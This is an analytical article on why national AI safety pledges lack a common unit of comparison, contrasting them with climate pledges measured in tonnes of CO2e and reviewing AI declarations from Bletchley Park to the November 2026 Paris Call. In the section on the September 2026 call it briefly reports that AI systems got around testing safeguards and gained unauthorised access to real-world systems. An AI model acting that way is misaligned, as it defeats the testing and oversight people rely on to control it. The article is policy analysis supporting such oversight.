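# Units of commitment and the comparability of national AI safety pledges

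## What a national AI safety pledge could promise

A national AI safety pledge is a commitment that a government sets for itself and announces to other governments, to make advanced artificial intelligence less dangerous. It may or may not be legally binding. Governments are usually concerned about AI that helps people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and about AI systems that people can no longer control. They have announced such pledges since 2023. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

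National AI safety pledges would be hard to compare because nobody has found a common unit for measuring them. Climate negotiators have largely solved this problem, since countries can convert their promises to cut emissions into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Suppose State A pledges to test every frontier model its companies build before release, and State B pledges to double the budget of its safety institute. Which state has promised more depends on what is measured. B has probably promised more money, although the increase may be small if the institute's budget was small to begin with. A's pledge places more demands on companies, unless no company in A builds frontier models, in which case it changes nothing. Which pledge would reduce the danger more depends on how good A's tests are and what B's institute does with the money, which the pledges don't specify.

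A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build nearly all of them. Laws define the category differently, but many laws and proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. More training compute tends to bring more capability, so *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a compute threshold as an initial filter for models that may carry high risk.

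A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators might ask the model questions about dangerous biology or try to talk it out of a refusal. A safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced models and researches their risks, whatever its official name. By early 2025, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up safety institutes or something similar. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) describes this as a decentralised model of governance, in which each jurisdiction's institute evaluates frontier models under interoperable standards.

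### Comparing, adding and judging adequacy

States A and B have each chosen their own commitment. If they then report their progress for others to examine, the arrangement is called pledge and review. The unit of commitment is the quantity or action in which a state expresses its pledge, such as tonnes, dollars, staff, tests performed, or hours allowed for reporting an accident. Reviewers may want to compare two pledges, add many together, or judge whether they are adequate, and each of these tasks requires more of the unit than the one before.

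To compare two pledges, a reviewer only needs to rank them. For example, a reviewer can rank a duty to test before release as stricter than a duty to test afterwards, without saying how much stricter. Ranking can be difficult even when both pledges use the same unit. If one state doubles a budget of 5 million dollars and another adds a tenth to a budget of 100 million, the first has made the larger relative increase, but the second has put in twice as much new money. Reviewers have to agree on whether to compare relative or absolute increases before they can rank the two.

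Adding pledges together requires a way to rank them and a unit that is worth the same everywhere. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether Chile or Norway avoids emitting it. Strictness has no such unit, so two moderately strict testing laws do not add up to one very strict law. Tests can be counted, but a reviewer would learn very little from the total, because some tests may be repeats on the same model, and a test may take an afternoon or three months.

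To judge whether pledges are adequate, reviewers need a stated aim and a way to know how much the pledges contribute to it. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming follows from a given total of emissions. No one can make a comparable estimate of how much each extra million dollars or each extra test reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely or how near such a catastrophe is. Reviewers can therefore easily compare and add pledges made in dollars, but they cannot say whether the total is enough.

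### Inputs, processes and outcomes

National pledges are hard to compare partly because governments promise different kinds of things. State B has made an input commitment, which is a promise of resources. State A has made a process commitment, which is a promise of actions or rules. A third state might make an outcome commitment, which is a promise about the resulting state of the world. For example, it might promise that no model released from its territory will give a novice effective help with a biological weapon.

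Inputs are the easiest to count, since an auditor can read a budget, but they are the least directly tied to safety. An institute can spend its money badly, and a ministry that has to show a doubled safety budget can relabel work it was already funding. The relabelling need not be dishonest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some safety work, such as incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, is clearly separate from work that makes models more capable, while other research, including much technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), advances both. They also warn of "safety-washing", which means describing advances in capability as safety work.

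Outcomes come closest to what people care about but are the hardest to observe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found the same trade-off when considering how parties to a treaty capping training compute would know when to relax the cap. A good condition for relaxing it would track the real risk and be verifiable. Finke concludes that these two properties generally conflict, because progress in research or in society's resilience is hard to establish beyond dispute. A fixed expiry date is very easy to verify, but its arrival is no evidence that AI has become safer. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy the condition whether or not doing so serves its purpose, and a national pledge would invite the same behaviour.

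The problem is worse for rare catastrophes, because when no disaster happens, a government cannot show that its policy prevented one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a policy halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then about 90%, against about 82% without the policy. An observer who initially thinks the policy is equally likely to have that effect or none should be only about 53% confident that it works after ten years without a catastrophe. Smaller accidents and near misses happen more often and so provide more evidence, which is one reason to want governments to report them. Guterres asked for more openness about both.

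Process commitments fall somewhere between. An inspector can confirm that State A tested a model, but the test does not establish that the model is safe. Evaluation is still an immature science, and Scholefield and colleagues describe how rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's results. They quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon.

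### When adding up makes sense

Even a perfect measure of each state's effort would leave open how the efforts combine. Protection from AI disasters is largely a public good, meaning that it is available to every country and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. States are therefore tempted to free-ride on protection that others provide. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Jack Hirshleifer, 1983) adds two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough for all.

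If xᵢ stands for the contribution of state i, and X for the amount that everyone enjoys, the rules are:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min xᵢ (the form Hirshleifer (1985) gave in a short correction to the article)
- Best shot: X = max xᵢ

The rule matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that three states contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, and then one of them adds 3 more.

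| Who adds 3 units | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| The lowest contributor | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| The middle contributor | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| The highest contributor | 19 | 2 | 12 |

Under summation, it makes no difference who does more, but under the other rules most of the extra effort is wasted. A reviewer who reported that the total had risen from 16 to 19 would then be accurate but misleading.

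Emissions cuts follow the summation rule, but keeping a dangerous model out of circulation looks more like a weakest-link problem. If a developer in one country publishes a model for anyone to download, copies reach every country, including those with strict testing laws. The outcome depends on the laxest state among those where a developer could build such a model. That group can grow, as Blomquist and colleagues warn, through "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. They classify basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction as weakest-link problems. They classify breakthroughs as best-shot problems, since one laboratory's discovery can serve everybody, and give the example of new methods of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. They also think some AI safety work adds up as emissions cuts do,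 such as the joint development of standards for safety assessment.

In the best-shot case, only the successful laboratory matters once a discovery exists, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be. Total research effort therefore matters before the discovery, even though it does not add up the way tonnes do. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%, not 50%.

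The rules also change the temptation to free-ride. Hirshleifer showed that public goods are underprovided much less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under best shot. A weak link lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, whereas in a best-shot problem each party can hope that somebody else will make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction on people who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI, because a government may benefit from being the weak link, for instance by attracting the developers that stricter states drive away.

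The economist Scott Barrett takes a more hopeful view of best-shot goods. He notes that a single country may have enough reason to pay for asteroid defence by itself, so the world will probably get it. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, because a country acting alone may still spend far less than would be best for everyone. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied Barrett's work to the development of superintelligent systems and classed the technical problem of controlling them as a best-shot good. But it feared that governments would race one another and neglect that problem. It classed avoiding the race as mutual restraint, Barrett's term for goods that consist in countries not doing something. His examples are the non-use of nuclear weapons and non-proliferation.

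This means it may not make sense to add the pledges of States A and B together. A's testing rule is a weakest-link contribution, which helps a good deal if other capable states have similar rules and much less if one of them has none. B's money could count as a best shot if it pays for research, or as part of a total if it pays for work on common standards. For the weakest-link part of the problem, reviewers could check whether every relevant state has reached some minimum instead of adding up a total, though they would still have to know what minimum is enough.

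### The Paris Agreement as a model

The best-known case of pledge and review is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each party sets its own pledge, the nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* gives the usual argument for this design. Negotiating binding targets collectively under the earlier Kyoto Protocol probably discouraged some large polluters, including the United States, from taking part, whereas the Paris Agreement let each country set its own target and attracted more than 190 parties. Parties must submit increasingly strong pledges but have no legal duty to achieve the cuts, so a state can promise little, or something infeasible, and expect no penalty beyond embarrassment.

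Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposed an "AI Paris Agreement" in *What AI Governance Demands* (2026), which Pearls and Irritations also published as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. Palacio values the climate agreement for its voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. Because the United States and China distrust each other over AI, Palacio would add the testing, limits and verification used in nuclear non-proliferation regimes. The agreement would include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards and independent testing of the riskiest systems. Nearly all of these are process commitments. Palacio names no quantity for the parties to measure, so they could perhaps check whether each had kept its commitments but could not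 compare how much those commitments were worth.

The Harvard International Review article notes that most experts who compare the two fields want to copy a different climate institution, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments. France and Canada proposed an AI version in 2018, according to *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos. Such a panel collects no pledges and so needs no unit of commitment, although its findings could help reviewers judge whether pledges are adequate. The literature review also records the objection that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and that scientists agree much less about some of the risks of AI.

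In *After Paris*, Jared Perlo (2025) treats the climate talks as a warning for AI summits. Governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach an agreement whose central emissions cuts are non-binding. Perlo argues that AI is moving too fast to repeat this, and wants the AI summits to begin serious work on binding agreements. Perlo concedes that the analogy is loose, since a few countries control frontier AI and treat it as a matter of national security. Perlo also complains that negotiators knew at the time that the Paris pledges were not enough. They could know this because they could add up the pledged cuts and compare the total with a temperature goal. Governments that pledge to make AI safer have no such total or goal.

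## Climate pledges and the Paris rulebook

Governments made different kinds of climate pledges in 2015. Some promised to cut emissions by a percentage, some to emit less for each dollar of output, and a few only listed policies. Analysts could still convert nearly all of these pledges into tonnes of emissions, because they all act on the same physical quantity and governments had largely agreed on how to estimate it.

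### Five kinds of target

The Paris Agreement lets each country choose the form of its NDC as well as its size. *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts across Countries* (Pizer, Aldy and Akimoto, 2015) describes the main forms that countries used in the run-up to the agreement. A reviewer needs different additional information to convert each form into tonnes of emissions.

| Kind of target | Example from 2015 | What a reviewer needs to know |
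|---|---|---|
| Absolute cut from a base year | European Union: 40% below 1990 by 2030 | Emissions in the base year |
| Cut in emissions per unit of GDP (an intensity target) | China: 60–65% below 2005 by 2030 | Base-year emissions and the growth of GDP |
| Cut below a forecast | Indonesia: 29% below its forecast for 2030 | The forecast |
| Peak year | China: carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 | The height of the peak and the path afterwards |
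| Policies without a number | Egypt: a list of measures in energy and other sectors | The effect of each measure |

Countries can change the form of their pledges from one to the next. South Korea first pledged a cut below forecast emissions, then switched to an absolute cut from 2018 levels. China has pledged to cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. Although this resembles an absolute cut, a reviewer still has to estimate how high the peak will be.

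Pledges without any number are rare. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty to which the Paris Agreement belongs, summarises the pledges every year. *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024) found that 94% of parties had numerical targets, while 6% had included strategies, policies or plans with nothing to quantify. It also found that 81% of parties had economy-wide targets, which cover all or almost all sectors, and that more of them were moving to absolute cuts.

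Coverage seems to have improved since then, though by how much depends on which countries are counted. According to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), 89% of the first 64 parties to submit new pledges set economy-wide targets, up from 81% in their previous pledges. Those 64 parties produce only about 30% of the world's emissions. The UN Development Programme's *What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action* puts the share at 75%, perhaps because it looked at more countries or counted only targets for 2035. By October 2026 the UNFCCC secretariat had pledges from 154 countries that produce 71% of emissions, according to *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story carried by Muser Press.

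### From percentages to tonnes

Suppose a state emits 100 million tonnes (Mt) a year and is considering three pledges. It could cut emissions by 20%, cut emissions per unit of GDP by 40%, or keep emissions 30% below a forecast of 180 Mt. For the intensity target, the sum is:

emissions in the target year = 100 × (1 − 0.40) × (GDP in the target year ÷ GDP in the base year)

| Pledge | Extra information | Emissions in the target year |
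|---|---|---|
| 20% absolute cut | None | 80 Mt |
| 40% intensity cut | GDP grows by half | 90 Mt |
| 40% intensity cut | GDP doubles | 120 Mt |
| 30% cut below forecast | The forecast is 180 Mt | 126 Mt |

The pledge with the smallest percentage allows the fewest emissions. The 40% intensity cut would match the 20% absolute cut only if GDP grew by a third. If GDP doubles, the state can meet its intensity pledge while emitting a fifth more than it does today.

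All three pledges can be converted to tonnes once the state gives its GDP assumption and its emissions forecast, but the state can choose these figures to make its pledge look stronger. If it raised the forecast from 180 to 200 Mt, the same 30% cut would allow 140 Mt instead of 126 Mt. Pizer and colleagues warn that governments could game forecasts in this way. Even an honest forecaster has to decide whether to include the effect of climate policies the country has already announced, and experts disagree about this.

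Peak years and lists of policies are harder to convert into emissions figures. A country that promises its emissions will peak in 2030 could peak at 110 Mt or 150 Mt. Promised solar farms that generate 5 million megawatt-hours a year would save about 5 Mt of carbon dioxide annually if they replace coal power, but only about 2 Mt if they replace gas. A reviewer can still estimate emissions from these pledges, but with a wider margin of error.

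### What parties must disclose

Governments adopted most of the detailed rules for the Paris Agreement, known as the Paris rulebook, in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. The rules for describing an emissions pledge are in decision 4/CMA.1, or UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21*. From its second NDC onwards, each party must provide the following, as far as it applies to the pledge:

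- **Reference point:** the base year or other starting point, the value of the indicator in that year, the target as a number, the sources of the data, and the circumstances in which the party might revise the values.
- **Period:** the start and end dates, and whether the target applies to a single year or to several.
- **Scope:** the sectors and gases that the pledge covers.
- **Planning:** how the government prepared the pledge, and how it used the results of the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of collective progress.
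- **Assumptions and methods:** how the party estimates emissions, how it built any baseline or forecast (including the models and main parameters), and whether it intends to cooperate with other countries to meet the target.
- **Fairness and ambition:** why the party considers its pledge fair and ambitious in its national circumstances.
- **Contribution to the goal:** how the pledge helps to meet the treaty's objective.

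These items would give a reviewer of the imaginary state much of what they need. The state would have to publish its 180 Mt forecast and explain its method, so others could check whether the forecast was inflated.

The decision also contains accounting rules for the reports parties submit every two years. A party must use the same definitions, data sources and methods when it reports as when it pledged. It should try to include every category of emissions, must explain any it leaves out, and should keep counting a source once it has started. Otherwise a government could meet its target by dropping a sector whose emissions had risen. Parties must also avoid double counting.

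The rules let each country choose its kind of target, base year, forecasting method and size of cut. Developed countries "should" adopt economy-wide absolute targets, while the decision only encourages developing countries to move towards economy-wide targets over time. The least developed countries and small island states may submit strategies and plans instead. A party whose pledge falls outside the standard methods can use its own method if it describes that method. In 2018, governments postponed their discussion of common features for all NDCs until 2024.

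The secretariat found that 91% of the 64 parties in its 2025 synthesis had supplied the information that the disclosure rules require. The figure measures only whether parties filled in the headings, and a country can fill in the fairness heading with any argument it likes.

### Making different gases comparable

Under IPCC guidelines, government statisticians usually calculate a country's emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. They rarely measure emissions directly. If drivers burn 10 billion litres of petrol in a year, and each litre releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the country records 23 million tonnes. Because countries use the same basic method, a reviewer can compare one country's figure with another's and check it against fuel statistics.

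Carbon dioxide is one of several gases that warm the planet. To add up emissions of different gases, statisticians use each gas's global warming potential (GWP), which is the heat that one tonne of the gas traps over a set period divided by the heat that one tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. They multiply the tonnes of each gas by its GWP and add the results to get a total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e).

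The Paris rules use the 100-year GWP values from the IPCC's fifth assessment, which are 28 for methane and 265 for nitrous oxide. A state that emits 60 Mt of carbon dioxide, 1 Mt of methane and 0.04 Mt of nitrous oxide therefore records 60 + 28 + 10.6 = 98.6 Mt of CO2e.

Over 20 years, though, methane traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide, because most of it breaks down within a couple of decades. On that horizon the same state would record about 150 Mt. The choice of period depends on how much people care about near-term warming compared with later warming, so no experiment could show that 100 years is right. The common unit is therefore partly a convention that governments had to agree on, although physics limits the range of disagreement. AI safety pledges lack a comparable measurement to limit disagreement about how many safety researchers are equivalent to one compute threshold.

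Pledges still differ in the gases they include. In the 2024 synthesis, all parties covered carbon dioxide, 91% covered methane and 89% nitrous oxide, but only 26% covered nitrogen trifluoride, an industrial gas. Some parties also used GWP values from older IPCC assessments, and the secretariat converted their figures before adding them up.

### The emissions gap

With pledges in tonnes, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) can compare their total with the level of emissions that would meet a temperature goal. It calls the difference the emissions gap. UNEP's executive summary for October 2026, reposted by the climate blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2e. If every country carries out its NDC in full, including the parts that are conditional on outside help, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above UNEP's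 pathway for staying below 2°C of warming. They would be 16 billion tonnes above the pathway that exceeds 1.5°C by the least and returns to it by 2100.

The NDCs would reduce emissions by 11–15% from 2025 to 2035. The median pathway requires a cut of 24% for the 2°C goal and 45% for the 1.5°C goal. UNEP's ranges suggest that the shortfall is more certain for 1.5°C. Pathways to that goal require cuts of 30–60%, so the pledges fall well short of even the least demanding one. The range for 2°C is 9–51%, and the pledges fall just inside it. Its low end presumably reflects pathways that make up for a slow start with steeper cuts later.

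In 2026, UNEP replaced its old 1.5°C pathway, which assumed deep cuts from 2020 that had not happened, with one that starts in 2025 and allows warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C. The gap is 16 billion tonnes against the new pathway and would have been 25 billion against the old one. UNEP's previous report had put it at 23 billion, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). Most of the drop from 23 to 16 billion came from accepting more warming, rather than from governments closing the gap. The new pathway also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible. Judging whether pledges are adequate therefore requires a target, which people can change, as well as an emissions total.

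The total has its own uncertainties. In the 2024 synthesis, the pledges would put 2030 emissions 5.9% below the 2019 level if countries met all their conditional targets, and 0.8% above it if they met none. So whether the pledges added up to a cut or an increase depended largely on whether poorer countries would get the money and technology they had asked for. Past emissions are uncertain too: UNEP's estimate for 2025 has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so UNEP cannot tell whether emissions rose or fell that year.

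A common unit is useful even when the numbers are this uncertain. It lets reviewers estimate how the total changes when a country leaves. In 2025 the UNFCCC secretariat estimated that pledges would cut emissions to 10% below 2019 levels by 2035. Muser Press reported that a year later the estimate was 6%, after the United States had left the Paris Agreement and actual pledges had replaced many that the secretariat had previously modeled. (UNEP's 11–15% is larger partly because it counts from 2025, when emissions were higher.) Reviewers can also estimate the effect of delay. UNEP estimates that every five years at current emissions levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

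Analysts can even translate all the pledges into a single estimate of warming. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), Simon Stiell, who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, put warming at about 2.6°C if countries carry out every current pledge. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives the same figure based on the targets for 2030 and 2035.

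### Why tonnes do not measure effort

None of this shows which country is trying hardest. Russia's emissions fell steeply after 1990 because its economy collapsed, and they have stayed well below the 1990 level since. The Kyoto Protocol measured most countries against 1990, so Russia looked like a climate leader even though it had little climate policy.

Effort matters in negotiations because a government that suspects others of free-riding has less reason to act. Before the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, the EU and Japan offered to adopt tougher targets if other developed countries made comparable reductions. But governments did not agree on how to measure comparable effort or whether to include emerging economies such as China and India.

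Pizer and colleagues propose three tests for a measure of effort. It should be comprehensive, capturing everything a country does to meet its commitment. It should be measurable and replicable, so that different analysts get the same value. And it should be universal, available for a wide range of countries. None of the six candidates they examined did well on all three.

Emissions relative to a base year are easy to observe for most countries, but they also respond to booms, slumps and changes in industry. A target for emissions per unit of GDP doesn't penalize a country for growing, but this ratio tends to fall in growing economies anyway as technology improves and services replace heavy industry. Such a target can also become harder to meet in a slump, because the emissions it allows shrink along with GDP.

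Emissions relative to a forecast come closer to measuring effort, because the forecast is meant to represent what would have happened without the policy. But no one can observe that outcome, and analysts with different models will disagree about it.

Carbon prices show how strong an incentive a government has created to avoid emitting another tonne of carbon dioxide. They exist only where there is a carbon tax or a trading scheme, and they miss other policies, such as efficiency standards. A government can also offset a carbon price by cutting other taxes on the same companies. Energy prices would reveal this because they reflect all taxes and subsidies together, but they also reflect whether a country has cheap gas.

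The last candidate is the cost of cutting emissions, usually as a share of GDP. Economists tend to think of effort this way, as what a society gives up. Analysts need detailed models to estimate this cost, and few models cover smaller economies. A high cost may also mean only that a government chose a wasteful policy.

Pizer and colleagues then applied several of these measures to four pledges from 2015, using an energy model from Akimoto's institute in Japan. The model covered only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and they called the results preliminary.

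| Measure | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions compared with 1990 | −15% | −40% | +354% | −28% |
| Emissions compared with 2005 | −27% | −35% | +117% | +14% |
| Emissions compared with the 2030 forecast | −36% | −42% | about 0 | −6% |
| Yearly change in emissions per unit of GDP, 2015–30 | −3.5% | −3.4% | −4.3% | −5.8% |
| Cost of avoiding the last tonne | $64 | $166 | $0 | $3 |
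| Total cost as a share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | about 0 | about 0 |

Russia ranks second of the four on emissions since 1990 and first on intensity, yet its pledge would have cost it almost nothing. The EU ranks last on intensity and first on all five other measures. A government that chose its own measure could therefore nearly always find one that made it look good. China's zero is uncertain because it depends on a forecast of Chinese growth, and Pizer and colleagues say that other assumptions could show more effort.

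They recommend using several measures together, much as economists judge an economy by its growth, inflation and unemployment. This gives a fuller picture, but when the measures disagree, it doesn't produce a ranking unless someone decides how much each one counts.

In 2016 Aldy, Pizer, Akimoto and others published a larger comparison in *Nature Climate Change*, using four models. They found that richer countries had generally pledged larger emissions cuts at higher cost. The cost of avoiding the last tonne of emissions differed between countries by a factor of around a hundred and rose almost in proportion to income. Total costs followed a less regular pattern, because climate policies also change the prices of traded goods. The finding that richer countries had promised more is more convincing because it came from several models, but the costs were estimates made before countries had carried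 out their pledges.

### Fairness and wide participation

Even if everyone agreed on how much effort each country was making, they could disagree about how much each ought to make. A cost of 0.4% of GDP is a heavier burden for a poor country than for a rich one. Many people also think countries with high past emissions should do more, and some would assign emissions to the countries that consume goods instead of those that make them.

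Pizer and colleagues separate measuring pledges from judging whether they are fair, and they describe several ways to judge fairness. Reviewers could rank countries or compare each with similar countries, but neither method would show whether any country was doing enough. Reviewers could instead compare each country with a benchmark. Under Kyoto, negotiators agreed on individual targets ranging from an 8% cut to a 10% increase, which one could call fair in the sense that governments had accepted them. Under Paris, nobody negotiates the individual pledges, and Pizer and colleagues thought governments were unlikely to adopt a formula for dividing the work. They expected independent researchers to keep proposing unofficial formulas.

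This objection limits what tonnes can be used for, but they are still useful. The atmosphere responds to total emissions, regardless of who made the effort to cut them or whether that effort was fairly divided. Reviewers can therefore say that the pledges together are too small even while governments argue about who should increase theirs. They could not do this if effort were the only common measure.

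Defenders of the Paris design argue that wide participation required loose rules about the form of a pledge. This is plausible, because a fast-growing country may refuse an absolute cap but accept an intensity target, and a very poor one may lack the statistics to set an economy-wide target. Kyoto set numerical limits only for developed countries, whereas by 2024 the Paris pledges covered 95% of global emissions. But nobody can know which countries would have stayed out under stricter rules, and the United States has left the agreement twice despite being free to choose any pledge.

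It is also unclear how much participation has achieved. Stiell, who runs the organisation he is crediting, claims that without UN climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, rather than 2.6°C. The lower figure assumes that governments keep all their promises. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, which probably explains some of the improvement. Climate policy helped to make them cheap, so it is hard to separate its effect from theirs.

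The loose rules were workable because reviewers could still convert most pledges into tonnes of emissions. Letting each state choose the form of its AI safety pledge might attract just as many participants, but reviewers would have no common unit for comparing the pledges. Governments could still borrow the disclosure rules. A state that promised to double its safety institute's budget would then have to give the base year, the end date, the spending it counts as safety work and how it counts it. Reviewers could at least check whether the state had kept its promise, and they would notice if it had met the target by relabelling old spending.

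## What states have promised since Bletchley Park

Governments have issued seven main sets of joint promises on AI safety since November 2023, when the UK held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. None commits a government to a specific quantity, such as a budget, a number of tests or a limit on risk. Apart from plans to meet again, only one promise had a deadline, and governments missed it.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge, or NDC, whereas governments that sign an AI declaration all make the same promises. Canada and Norway, for example, have signed both of the most recent texts, so their written pledges are the same. A reviewer could only compare what the two governments do afterwards, which neither text requires them to report.

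### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. Governments resolved to identify risks of shared concern, to develop their own policies for those risks, which they accepted could differ between countries, and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also stated that developers of frontier models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged these developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. A government could have kept these promises without passing a law or spending much extra money.

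Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, which later formed an international network. Companies announced separate voluntary commitments the same day. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. China signed neither government text.

The ministers in Seoul made the most precise promise of the series. They planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. But when governments met in Paris in February 2025, their final statement contained no thresholds. Anyone could see that they had missed the deadline, whereas their promise to support safety institutes had no deadline to check.

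According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Paris meeting moved away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards the adoption of AI. The French text of the summit statement, posted by the Gendarmerie nationale, has a paragraph on trust and security in which governments praised the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to continue addressing the risks that AI poses to the integrity of information. It is hard to show that a government has broken this promise when nobody has recorded what it was already doing.

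About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement. The United States and the UK refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. In a column in the Deccan Herald, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called ambiguous pledges a step backwards. He wanted governments to turn the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to test new systems before release and share the results.

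In New Delhi in February 2026, governments organised their declaration around seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras. On safety, they recognised the importance of secure systems and industry-led voluntary measures. They also took note of the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. The declaration perhaps requires less of its signatories than any of the other texts. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China and the UK, which is more than had signed any of the others.

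### The September call

Seven months later a smaller group of leaders asked for much more. They had recently seen AI systems get around testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they wanted AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains their three demands.

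The leaders first call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd here because a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself. Governments can impose one, but the leaders who signed did not promise to.

They then call on governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories could do all of this themselves, but they did not settle who would do what, or by when.

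Finally, they want UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers some action. For example, states might agree to meet once a model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

The call comes closer than any of the other texts to proposing a common measure for AI danger. With agreed thresholds, every state could at least tell whether a given model had crossed one. States would first have to agree on the thresholds, who tests for them and whose results count, none of which the call specifies. Crossing a threshold would also lead only to a meeting, where states would still have to decide what to do.

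### The Paris Call

The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* followed on 9 November 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants in Paris and online, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the aims that Macron said all participants supported: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Companies signed alongside governments, so some promises apply to both and others to only one.

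Governments, researchers and developers together commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format "to ensure comparability", and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

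This is the only place in the seven texts where governments promise comparability, but the promise covers test results rather than pledges. That would still be useful, because if two institutes test the same model for help with cyberattacks and report their results in the same way, readers can see whether the results agree. But the signatories have not set a minimum number of evaluations, so a government that publishes three complies as fully as one that publishes thirty. They may also leave out sensitive findings. The results that other governments most need, those about biological weapons and cyberattacks, are probably the most sensitive.

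All signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on the authority, so two signatories could both comply strictly while meeting very different standards.

Governments make only one firm promise that is theirs alone, which is to offer secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. This is a process commitment, and an outsider could check whether the channels exist. On legal liability, governments only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

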